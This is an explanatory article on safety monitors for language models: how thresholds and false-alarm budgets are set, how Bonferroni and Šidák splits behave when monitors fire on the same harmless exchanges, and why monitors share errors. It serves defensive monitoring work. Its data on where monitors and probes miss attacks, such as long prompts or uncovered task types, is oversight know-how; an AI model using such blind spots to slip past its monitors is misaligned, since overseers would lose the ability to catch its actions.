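# Correlated AI safety monitors and false-alarm budgets

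## Monitors, thresholds and false-alarm budgets

Companies that offer large language models run automated checks, called *monitors*, on the models' traffic. Some monitors look for people misusing the model, for instance to write malware. Others look for misconduct by the model itself, especially when it works as an *agent*, carrying out a task on its own by calling software tools. A monitor scores an exchange (a user's message and the model's reply) or an agent's action, and fires when the score passes a set level, the *threshold*. Each firing is an *alert*. Depending on the system, an alert may block the reply, send the case to a slower and more accurate monitor, or send it to a human reviewer.

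Large developers run several monitors over the same traffic, and each one sometimes flags a harmless exchange. Someone has to decide how many false alarms the monitors may raise in total and how to divide that budget among them. The division is simple arithmetic if the monitors' false alarms fall on different exchanges, but much more complicated if they overlap.

Most monitors are classifiers, prompted models or activation probes. A classifier is a model trained to separate harmful text from harmless text. A prompted model is a general-purpose language model with written instructions about what to look for. An activation probe is a much smaller model that reads the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes anyway as it processes text. This makes probes very cheap to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at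 Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were nearly as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### From score to alert

A monitor's score depends on how the monitor is set up as well as on the model behind it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by what part of the conversation it sees, at which messages it runs, and how it computes suspicion. In the paper's evaluation, the score is an average of several samples from the monitor, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pramod and colleagues count a harmless run as a false alarm if the score reaches the threshold at any point. An agent's run can contain dozens of messages, so a monitor that scores each of them has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm.

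A monitor's *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless exchanges on which it fires. Its detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges on which it fires, and the rest are misses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The scores of harmful and harmless exchanges usually overlap, and when they do, no threshold eliminates both false alarms and misses.

Developers often choose a threshold by fixing the false-alarm rate first and accepting the detection rate that results. The developer runs the monitor on a sample of harmless traffic, called a *benign reference set*, and ranks the scores. To allow a 0.1% rate on a set of 10,000 exchanges, the developer sets the threshold so that only the ten highest scores trigger an alarm. The size of the set limits how finely the developer can adjust the rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of alarms in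 industrial plants, notes that the false-alarm rate jumps each time the threshold crosses another normal sample's score. With 1,000 reference exchanges, the smallest nonzero rate a developer can measure is 0.1%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used this method in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for classifiers that guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to ignore its safety training. They set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On Anthropic's production traffic, two systems with this setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. Both rates are low, but the first is nearly double the second even though the systems had the same rate on WildChat, because a false-alarm rate depends on the traffic it is measured on.

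Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a "hard negative", a harmless security question that resembles an attack. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare, that a monitor should almost never fire on ordinary prompts, and that an occasional mistake on a security question is tolerable. The probe they selected for further tests fired on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives, so a security instructor would trigger false alarms far more often than most other customers would. It missed 8.6% of short attacks.

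### When harm is rare

When harmful exchanges are rare, even a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 10,089 exchanges it flags, about 1 in 112 is harmful.

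The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates, with everything else the same.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million exchanges | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | nearly 1 in 2 |

Catching more of the harmful exchanges hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if a monitor caught all 100 at a 1% false-alarm rate, only one in 101 of its flags would be correct. Nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering the false-alarm rate, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones 9,999 to 1.

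People tend to look at the low error rate and forget how rare the harm is, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Computer security researchers faced this problem long before it arose with language models. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting intruders needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022) revisits that argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and complains that the field still has no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be.

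The share of a monitor's flags that are right depends on the assumed share of harmful traffic, which varies widely between evaluations. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict that an agent is about to act unethically, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that only just met both conditions would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 in 370 of that monitor's flags would be right. Even at 8%, *PreAct-Bench* found no model with the balance of errors that reliable deployment requires.

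*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who use a computer's own legitimate tools. The detector produced far more false positives than expected, but the paper favors having human analysts sift through them, since a stricter threshold might let real attacks through. That is reasonable where an alert takes an analyst a few minutes to review and there are enough analysts. It is much less reasonable where an alert blocks a customer's reply, because a false alarm then affects the customer before any analyst has looked at it.

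### From a rate to a workload

To know whether reviewers can keep up, a developer has to convert the false-alarm rate into a number of cases. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* does this for a plant whose detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% then means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. Another detector in that study gave roughly one score for every 20 from the others, so at the same rate it would interrupt the operators far less often. For language models, the same rate can mean very different workloads depending on whether it is measured per message, per exchange or per agent run.

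OpenAI uses a monitor based on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its own coding agents' work. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported in March that, by the company's figures, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's session, including its reasoning and tool calls. The monitor examines each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. About 1,000 conversations drew moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

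If "tens of millions" means at least ten million, those 1,000 conversations, about seven a day, are at most 1 in 10,000 of the total. Sending reviewers 1% of the same ten million trajectories would have given them 100,000 cases, more than 650 a day. The 1 in 10,000 figure is not a false-alarm rate, because it includes staged attacks and real misbehaviour and leaves out whatever the monitor graded below moderate. A low alert count is also weak evidence about misses, which OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence on open-ended traffic.

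Counting alerts can also overestimate reviewers' workload, because reviewers may handle alerts with the same underlying cause as a single case, called an *incident*.

### Budgets for one monitor and for several

A *per-monitor budget* is the false-alarm rate that a developer allows a single monitor. Pramod and colleagues treat it as a constraint, under which the monitor should detect as much as possible while firing on at most a fixed share of harmless runs. They set that share at 10%, which is workable for comparing monitors on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. That rate would hardly be practical in a live service, where the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues used is a more realistic guide.

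One monitor is seldom enough, because different monitors miss different things. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of the probes each flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. On attacks inside very long prompts, Flash missed 6% and the probe missed 88%. The probe did better on attacks that used known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% while Flash missed 8.7%. A developer using both would have fewer gaps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) also lists several layers, starting with activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, followed by human response.

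With several monitors, the false-alarm rate that users experience depends on all of them together. A *flagged exchange* is an exchange on which at least one monitor fires. The *combined false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that are flagged. If any one alert is enough to block a reply, the service blocks this share of harmless exchanges.

The combined rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the single rates. The lower limit holds because every exchange on which the monitor with the highest rate fires is flagged. For five monitors at 1% each, the combined rate is between 1% and 5%.

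The upper limit gives the simplest way to divide a total budget. In a *Bonferroni split*, the developer gives each monitor a share of the budget, and the shares add up to the total. If *K* monitors share a total budget *a* equally, each gets *a/K*, so a total of 0.1% over five monitors gives 0.02% each. As long as each monitor stays within its share, the combined rate stays within the budget, however the monitors are correlated. A harmless exchange that sets off two monitors is counted twice in the sum of their rates but only once in the combined rate, so overlap can only push the combined rate below the budget.

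The Šidák formula, which also comes from the statistics of multiple testing, needs a stronger assumption. Suppose each monitor has a false-alarm rate *b*. Its chance of staying silent on a harmless exchange is then 1 − *b*. If the monitors are independent, the chance that all *K* stay silent is (1 − *b*)^*K*, and the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*K*. Setting this equal to the total budget *a* and solving for *b* gives

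*b* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/*K*).

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives both the Šidák and Bonferroni formulas for a system in which two detectors watch a safety classifier for changes in its traffic. One detector follows the classifier's scores and the other its internal representations. Leong notes that the Šidák level holds for independent detectors, that Bonferroni is needed under arbitrary dependence, and that the study established no condition under which Šidák would be valid for these two.

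At the false-alarm budgets that live services use, the choice between the Šidák and Bonferroni formulas hardly matters. For five monitors and a total budget of 0.1%, Šidák allows each monitor a rate of 0.020008% and Bonferroni allows 0.02%, a difference of one false alarm per monitor in about 12 million harmless exchanges. In the worst case for Šidák, where no two monitors ever fire on the same exchange, the combined rate would be only 0.10004%. At the 10% budget of Pramod and colleagues, the gap is larger but still modest, at 2.09% against 2%.

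It does matter whether the monitors are independent. Two monitors are independent on harmless traffic if one firing doesn't change the chance that the other fires. Two monitors with false-alarm rates of 1% each fire on 10,000 of a million harmless exchanges. If they are independent, the second fires on 1% of the exchanges that set off the first, so *co-firing*, where both fire on the same exchange, happens 100 times. Together they flag 19,900 exchanges, almost as many as the 20,000 that the Bonferroni sum allows for.

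Two monitors are positively correlated if they fire together more often than they would if they were independent. For example, both might react to the same phrase when a pharmacist asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. Suppose each monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate on a million harmless exchanges. If questions like the pharmacist's make both monitors fire on 6,000 of those exchanges, they flag 14,000 in total. If they always fire together, they flag 10,000. A developer who checks each monitor separately cannot tell these cases apart, because the individual false-alarm rates are the same.

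## What an equal budget split does when monitors fire together

Suppose a developer runs ten monitors over a million harmless exchanges a day and can tolerate false alarms on 1% of them, or 10,000 exchanges. It splits that budget equally, so each monitor may fire on 0.1%, or 1,000 exchanges. All ten monitors fire on the same 0.08% of exchanges, which are questions about fatal doses and similar topics. Each monitor also fires alone on another 0.02%, which uses up the rest of its allowance.

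The shared trigger accounts for 800 flagged exchanges, and the monitors add 200 each, or 2,000 more. The total of 2,800 is a combined false-alarm rate of 0.28%, which leaves 72% of the budget unused. The monitors still raise 10,000 alerts, because each of the 800 shared exchanges produces ten. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but any group of overlapping monitors will raise more alerts than it flags exchanges.

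### Overlap changes the number of flagged exchanges but not the number of alerts

The expected number of alerts depends only on the monitors' individual false-alarm rates. A monitor with a 0.1% rate raises about 1,000 alerts in a million harmless exchanges, so ten such monitors raise 10,000 on average, however much their alerts overlap.

The combined rate depends on how much the monitors' alerts overlap. It lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates, or between 0.1% and 1% for the ten monitors. It equals the sum of the rates divided by the average number of alerts per flagged exchange. In the example, 10,000 alerts fall on 2,800 flagged exchanges, an average of about 3.6 each, so the combined rate is 1% divided by 3.6, or 0.28%.

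Statisticians call the expected number of false alarms the per-family error rate, and the probability of at least one the familywise error rate. Frane, in *Are Per-Family Type I Error Rates Relevant in Social and Behavioral Science?*, traces both to John Tukey's work of 1953. A Bonferroni split limits both, and Frane notes that a limit on the expected number is the stricter standard. Whether the ten monitors have used their full budget depends on what it is meant to limit. If it limits reviewers' work, and each alert needs a separate review, the developer has used all of it. If it limits blocked replies, the developer has used 28% of it, because a reply is blocked once however many monitors fire.

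The table shows the combined rate for ten monitors at 0.1% each under several kinds of overlap. Each of the six cases produces 10,000 alerts a day on average.

| How the monitors' false alarms are related | Flagged exchanges per day | Combined rate | Budget unspent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never on the same exchange | 10,000 | 1% | none |
| Independent | 9,955 | 0.996% | 0.4% |
| Normally distributed scores, correlation 0.5 | about 8,300 | 0.83% | 17% |
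| Normally distributed scores, correlation 0.9 | about 3,600 | 0.36% | 64% |
| Shared trigger, as in the example | 2,800 | 0.28% | 72% |
| Identical monitors | 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |

The two middle rows assume that scores on harmless traffic follow a bell curve and that every pair of monitors has the same correlation. A correlation of 0.5 leaves only about a sixth of the budget unused, because the thresholds are so far out in the tail that about 5% of one monitor's false alarms coincide with those of any given other monitor. A trigger that pushes all ten scores over the threshold at once leaves far more unused. A developer who knows only that two monitors' scores are moderately correlated therefore knows little about how often they raise the same false alarms.

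Dey (2021), in *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions*, studied the same model for larger numbers of tests. With very many tests, the combined rate under a Bonferroni split is at most the budget times one minus the correlation, and it approaches zero as the number of tests grows. The decline is so slow that Dey needed something like 100 million tests to get close to zero. In simulations with 100 and 500 tests, the combined rate was higher than the formula allows. The formula also fails for ten monitors, since with a 1% budget and a correlation of 0.5 it gives a maximum of 0.5%, while the actual rate is 0.83%. Results about extreme waste of the budget with very many tests are therefore a poor guide for a developer with ten monitors.

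Some evidence from real monitors suggests that the waste can be small. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each of seven monitors to fire on 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The pair that let the fewest harmful requests through had a combined false-alarm rate of 1.8%, compared with 2% if their false alarms had never overlapped, so about a fifth of each monitor's false alarms coincided with the other's. That is about twenty times the overlap expected if the monitors were independent, but it leaves only a tenth of their joint budget unspent. However, this is one pair out of 21, and choosing the pair by what it catches may favor monitors that differ from each other.

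The limits on the combined rate hold only if the individual rates are measured on the same traffic and in the same set-up as the combined rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), measuring seven safeguards one at a time implied a false-refusal rate of 60% for the full stack, but the measured rate was 83%. When one safeguard rewrites a prompt before the next one reads it, the second judges a different input from the one it was tested on.

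### What the unspent budget costs in detection

At a fixed threshold, a monitor catches the same share of harmful exchanges however much its alarms overlap with those of other monitors. *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons in the analysis and sample size* (Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler, 2019) calls the equivalent quantity in clinical trials marginal power, the chance of detecting an effect on one particular outcome, and distinguishes it from disjunctive power, the chance of detecting an effect on at least one outcome. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (Hiltunen and Rho, 2026) calls Bonferroni "notorious for its low power when tests are dependent". Its power is low compared with that of a looser threshold that would also have stayed within the budget.

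The loss is easiest to calculate for identical monitors. Suppose scores on harmless exchanges are normally distributed, and scores on harmful exchanges follow the same distribution shifted up by three standard deviations. A monitor that fires on 0.1% of harmless exchanges has a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average. That is slightly above the average harmful score, so the monitor catches only 46% of harmful exchanges. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold drops to 2.33 standard deviations and the monitor catches 75%.

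Ten identical monitors always fire together, so they catch only what one of them catches. If each has a tenth of the 1% budget, the group catches 46% and its combined false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If each has the full 1%, the group catches 75% and its combined rate is 1%, the rate the developer was willing to accept. *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (2016) derives the same two extremes for normally distributed test results. The correction needed falls from essentially the full Bonferroni correction at zero correlation to none as the correlation approaches 1.

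With 100 harmful exchanges for every million harmless ones, the looser threshold would catch 29 more harmful exchanges a day and raise about 9,000 more false alarms. Some developers would reject that trade, but a developer who sets a budget of 1% has already accepted it. One who thinks that is too many false alarms should openly choose a lower budget, because a split that happens to use less than the full budget doesn't let the developer control how low the false-alarm rate goes.

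The loss grows with the number of monitors that share the budget:

| Identical monitors sharing a 1% budget | False-alarm rate allowed to each | Harmful exchanges caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 39% |

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a defense of the method for online experiments, argues that people exaggerate its drawbacks. It notes that Bonferroni is conservative under positive correlation, when a correction is less necessary, and finds the method materially restrictive only for teams that test eight or more success metrics. Correlation has the same effect on monitors. When they overlap, an equal split errs towards fewer false alarms, so users never face more than the developer planned. But the threshold of eight doesn't apply to monitors, since the table shows that a second identical monitor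 already lowers detection by nine percentage points, and most of the loss at ten monitors has occurred by the fifth.

Real monitors' false alarms partly overlap, so the thresholds they could use lie between those for identical and independent monitors. The ten monitors with the shared trigger use 28% of their budget. If the pattern of overlap stayed the same at looser thresholds, each monitor's false-alarm rate could rise from 0.1% to about 0.36% before the combined rate reached 1%. With the same bell-shaped scores, each monitor would then catch 62% of harmful exchanges instead of 46%. If every monitor were given the full 1%, the same pattern would put the combined rate at 2.8%, nearly three times the budget. The pattern may well change as thresholds move, so the developer would have to measure the combined rate again at the new settings.

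Using the whole false-alarm budget doesn't guarantee that several monitors will catch more than one. Karne tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that the target model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, while all seven together missed 184 at a combined rate of 1%. Adding the other monitors meant setting a stricter threshold for the best one, and they didn't catch enough to make up for what it then missed. A Bonferroni split would have made the thresholds at least as strict.

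### Why alerts come in bursts

Overlap leaves the average number of alerts alone but makes the number less steady. In the ten-monitor example, each exchange that contains the shared trigger adds ten alerts at once. If exchanges arrive independently of one another, the number of such exchanges varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about √800, or 28, which amounts to 283 alerts. The 2,000 separate alarms have a standard deviation of about 45. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the daily total is

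√(283² + 45²) ≈ 286.

It would be about 100 if the ten monitors were independent and about 316 if they were identical, so the shared trigger already produces most of the variation possible with ten monitors at this rate.

For a service this large, 286 is still less than 3% of the daily total, so reviewers would hardly notice it. Reviewers at a service with 10,000 exchanges a day would notice the variation. They would see an average of 100 alerts a day with a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 10 if the monitors were independent, so days with 130 or 140 alerts would be fairly common.

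The calculation also doesn't account for triggers clustering in time, which is the most likely cause of a day with far more alerts than usual. Suppose a news story about a poisoning doubles the number of exchanges with the shared trigger, from 800 to 1,600. Alerts then rise by 80%, from 10,000 to 18,000, while flagged exchanges rise by only 29%, from 2,800 to 3,600. An engineer who watches only the alert count might conclude that an attack is under way or that a monitor has broken.

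Genomics offers a much more extreme example. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running thousands of tests on each of about 610,000 datasets in which there was nothing to find. Under a common correction that is less strict than Bonferroni, more than 95% of the datasets gave no false findings. In the rest, the tests sometimes wrongly picked out as many as 20% of the measured features, and sometimes about 85% in data on metabolites, which are more strongly correlated. Correlation made the number of false findings more variable at every significance level the paper considered, including Bonferroni's. One of these datasets is comparable to a single exchange that ten monitors score, where usually none of them fires and occasionally nearly all do. A busy service's daily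 total is much steadier because it adds up a million such exchanges.

### When an equal split works well

A Bonferroni split is exact when no two monitors flag the same harmless exchange and each monitor uses its full share. The ten monitors would then flag 10,000 different exchanges, which is the whole budget. Specialized monitors can come close to this. A monitor that reacts only to computer code and another that reacts only to questions about pathogens will seldom raise a false alarm on the same exchange. Ten independent monitors would also use nearly the whole budget, flagging 9,955 exchanges, 45 fewer than it allows. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* is therefore slightly off in describing the method as exact for independent monitors.

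The split also keeps the combined rate within the budget under every other kind of dependence. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* calls it a popular misconception that Bonferroni assumes something about dependence. The Šidák formula, by contrast, can slightly exceed the budget when monitors are negatively dependent, meaning that they fire together less often than independent monitors would, as the specialized monitors for code and pathogens do.

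Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, notes that a much looser threshold than Bonferroni's would still be valid under strong positive dependence, but that in practice people often don't know how their tests depend on one another. A scientist who runs each test once may have no way to find out. A developer can count how often its monitors fire together, because they score the same traffic every day. Geneticists also have large datasets in which to measure correlation, and they often divide the error budget by an effective number of independent tests instead of the actual number, as *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* explains. The equal split is a sensible default for new monitors with no logs, but it becomes harder to justify once the developer has enough logged traffic to measure the overlap.

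### Wasted budget and misleading totals

An equal split can make thresholds stricter than the budget requires, so that the monitors miss harmful exchanges they could have caught. It can also mislead people who read the sum of the monitors' rates, or the number of alerts, as a measure of what users or reviewers experience. These problems can occur together, but they have different remedies.

In the ten-monitor example, false alarms affect 0.28% of harmless exchanges, but adding up the individual rates gives 1%, about 3.6 times the true rate. A manager who relies on the sum might reject an eleventh monitor because the budget seems full, or tighten thresholds after complaints even though the combined rate is already far below its limit.

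The 800 exchanges with the shared trigger make up 29% of the flagged exchanges but produce 80% of the alerts. If the review software opens a separate case for every alert, reviewers face 10,000 cases, and many exchanges appear more than once, some as many as ten times. If it groups alerts by exchange, they face 2,800 cases, and fewer still if it also groups exchanges with a common cause. A staffing plan based on the alert count would be right for the first set-up but would greatly overestimate the number of cases in the others.

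A developer can fix either problem and still have the other. If it reports flagged exchanges correctly but leaves every monitor at 0.1%, it still misses harmful exchanges it could catch within the budget. A developer that loosens the thresholds until the combined rate reaches 1% uses the full budget, but if it still reports the sum of the individual rates, it will report about 3.6% and someone may order it to tighten the thresholds again. Correcting the reports is much easier than loosening the thresholds safely. It requires an identifier for each exchange in the alert log, so that the developer can count each flagged exchange once. Loosening the thresholds safely requires every monitor's scores on the same harmless traffic, including scores too low to trigger an alert.

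## Why separate monitors raise the same false alarms

Two monitors with different names and owners will flag the same harmless exchange if they share something that makes it look harmful. They may run on the same underlying model or have learned from the same examples. Their instructions may contain the same sentence, they may read the same misleading text, or one may react to what the other has done. The cause is worth identifying because each one needs a different fix. For example, replacing the model behind one monitor does little if both follow the same badly worded policy.

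Most of the evidence comes from research on *model judges*, language models that grade answers or check other models' actions. A prompted monitor is a model judge with a threshold. The studies usually use the *phi coefficient* to measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap. This is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, here whether each judge made a mistake. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

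### Shared base model

Developers build many monitors from a few pretrained models. One monitor may be a model with written instructions, another a fine-tuned copy of that model, and a third a probe that reads its activations. All three start from the same internal representation of the text. If the model represents a pharmacist's question about fatal doses in much the same way as a poisoner's, every monitor built on it starts out prone to mistaking one for the other.

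In a log, monitors that share a base model should raise alarms together more often than other pairs do, including on exchanges that have no phrase or topic in common. Their scores should also rise and fall together below the alarm thresholds, and an update to the base model may change the false alarms of all these monitors on the same day.

Using a different model for each monitor reduces the overlap, but by less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The phi coefficient between two judges' errors averaged 0.391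 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 sentence pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average.

Kohli expresses this as an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the average of the nine actual judges. It was 2.18 on this dataset and 2.35 and 2.48 on two others. The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%.

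In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a larger panel at Amazon. They ran seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported particular facts, such as a laptop stand's color. Across 12,726 products, the average correlation between the 21 judges' errors was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. It still did better than any single judge, so judges with correlated errors can be worth combining.

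Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested more directly how much the model family matters. Fifteen open-weight models from five families judged whether fixed claims were true, and the study counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. That rate depends on the two models' error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the phi coefficient *ρ* between their errors:

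P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the term with *ρ* is what the correlation adds. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of activation probe to read each model's verdict. With the first, the average correlation was lower for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models got wrong was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With the second, the correlation was again lower across families (0.35 against 0.42), but shared error was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%). They conclude that mixing families does little to reduce shared error.

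Their conclusion depends on error rates far higher than a deployed monitor's false-alarm rate. The formula also holds for false alarms, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two monitors' false-alarm rates. The table applies it to two monitors with equal rates.

| Error rate of each monitor | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong at correlation 0.26 | Both wrong at correlation 0.36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
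| 20% | 4% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.026% | 0.036% |

At a 20% error rate, many errors would coincide even if they were independent, so lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes only a sixth of the shared errors. At 0.1%, nearly all the overlap comes from the correlation, and the same change removes more than a quarter of it. Mixing model families may therefore reduce shared false alarms more than Gorbett and colleagues found for errors of judgment. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the correlation can change with the threshold. If the scores are bell-shaped, the correlation weakens as the threshold gets stricter.

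Using a monitor that isn't a language model seems to make a much larger difference. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared four model judges with a set of 174 rules that each look for a text pattern in an agent's proposed action. All five checked the same 1,119 actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same 29, when independent errors would have led them to share about six. The rules missed 13.4%, and shared seven misses with one of those judges, close to the eight expected from independent errors.

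The median correlation between two judges' misses was 0.34 or 0.43, depending on whether sending an action to a human counts as catching it. The median correlation between the rules' misses and a judge's was close to zero under either definition. Yang found no advantage in mixing judges from different vendors, at least among judges with a full record of which model version answered.

Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. The tests failed to establish independence, partly because there were too few joint misses. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud and network tasks that they didn't cover, so a different kind of monitor may fail on different cases and still miss many dangerous actions.

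### Shared training data and labels

Monitors with different base models can learn the same mistake from the same examples. Suppose annotators marked every question about picking locks as harmful, including those from people locked out of their homes. Two classifiers trained on those labels will both flag the next question from someone who is locked out. Two classifiers can also share false alarms if a single model wrote their synthetic examples of harmful requests, because both may learn to detect that model's phrasing instead of harm. Using one monitor's verdicts as training labels for another can also pass the first monitor's false alarms on to the second.

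If two classifiers raise the same false alarms because they share training data, those false alarms should resemble particular training examples. They will tend to cluster around topics that the data rarely showed in a harmless form. If the developer corrects the labels and retrains both classifiers, both should stop raising these false alarms. If a prompted monitor that never saw those examples also raised them, it should continue to do so.

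Gorbett and colleagues ran a small test of the effect of shared training data. They normally fitted both probes in a pair on the same labeled claims. For this test, they refitted each probe on a separate half of those claims. For one kind of probe, the correlation between errors fell by 0.043 from a starting value between roughly 0.35 and 0.42. For the other kind it hardly changed, and the rate of shared errors stayed the same for both kinds. The drop of 0.043 may overstate the effect, since the probes also became less accurate with half as much data.

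This test provides little evidence about shared labeling mistakes. Both halves came from the same datasets, so a bias in how the original annotators labeled claims would have affected both probes equally. The split removed only the effect of which claims happened to be sampled. For monitors, a more useful test would compare classifiers trained on data from separate teams with separate labeling guidelines.

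Models from different companies also learn from overlapping collections of public text, which may be why they share errors. Kohli's nine judges, which came from seven model families, shared a bias toward calling two sentences contradictory, much as an overcautious monitor raises too many alarms. Contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of items, but wrongly answering "contradiction" made up 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong. The study doesn't establish what caused this bias.

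Bad labels can also make monitors appear to share false alarms when the monitors are right. If a few harmful exchanges are mistakenly included in the benign reference set, every good monitor will flag them, and the developer will count each one as a shared false alarm. Gorbett and colleagues note the equivalent problem in their data, where two accurate probes would both seem wrong about a mislabeled claim. If nearly every monitor flags the same exchanges, the developer should therefore have someone read them before concluding that the monitors are wrong.

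### Shared policy wording

A company usually has one usage policy, and its staff copy the wording into the instructions of several monitors. Taken literally, a sentence such as "flag requests for information that could help someone injure another person" covers questions about kitchen knives, boxing and the side effects of medicines. Monitors that apply it this way will flag the same harmless questions even if they run on different models. The wording can also affect trained classifiers if annotators used it as their guideline.

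This cause is one of the easier ones to recognize if the monitors record a reason for each alert, because the reasons will cite the same clause. The overlap should also begin or change on the day someone edited the policy, and it should involve monitors with different base models. To confirm the cause, the developer can rewrite the clause, change nothing else, and score the shared false alarms again.

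Scarinci and colleagues ran each of the seven models in their panel with three substantially different prompts, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of wording and model family. With three judges, one prompt on each of three model families gave 91.8% accuracy, while three prompts on a single family gave 89.9%. Rewording the instructions for a single model therefore added less useful variety than changing the model. But all three prompts asked for the same decision with the same three possible answers. Paraphrasing a safety policy would not correct a threshold set in the wrong place.

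Kohli's and Yang's studies cannot separate the two causes. Kohli tried three versions of the prompt but gave all nine judges the same version each time, and the effective number of votes stayed between about 2.0 and 2.5. Yang also used one prompt template for every judge. Some of the correlation between judges from different vendors may therefore come from their shared instructions. The rules in Yang's study received no instructions, which could be one reason their misses correlated so weakly with the judges' misses. Testing a few pairs of judges that use different policies as well as different models would help separate these causes.

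### Shared input text

Sometimes the monitors share only their input. A novelist's draft may contain a convincing threat, or a customer's template may attach the same alarming legal notice to thousands of messages. Any monitor may flag such a passage, regardless of who built it. The flagged exchanges will contain the same passage or the same kind of document, and they may come in bursts from a single customer. If the developer removes the passage and scores the exchanges again, all the monitors should stop flagging them.

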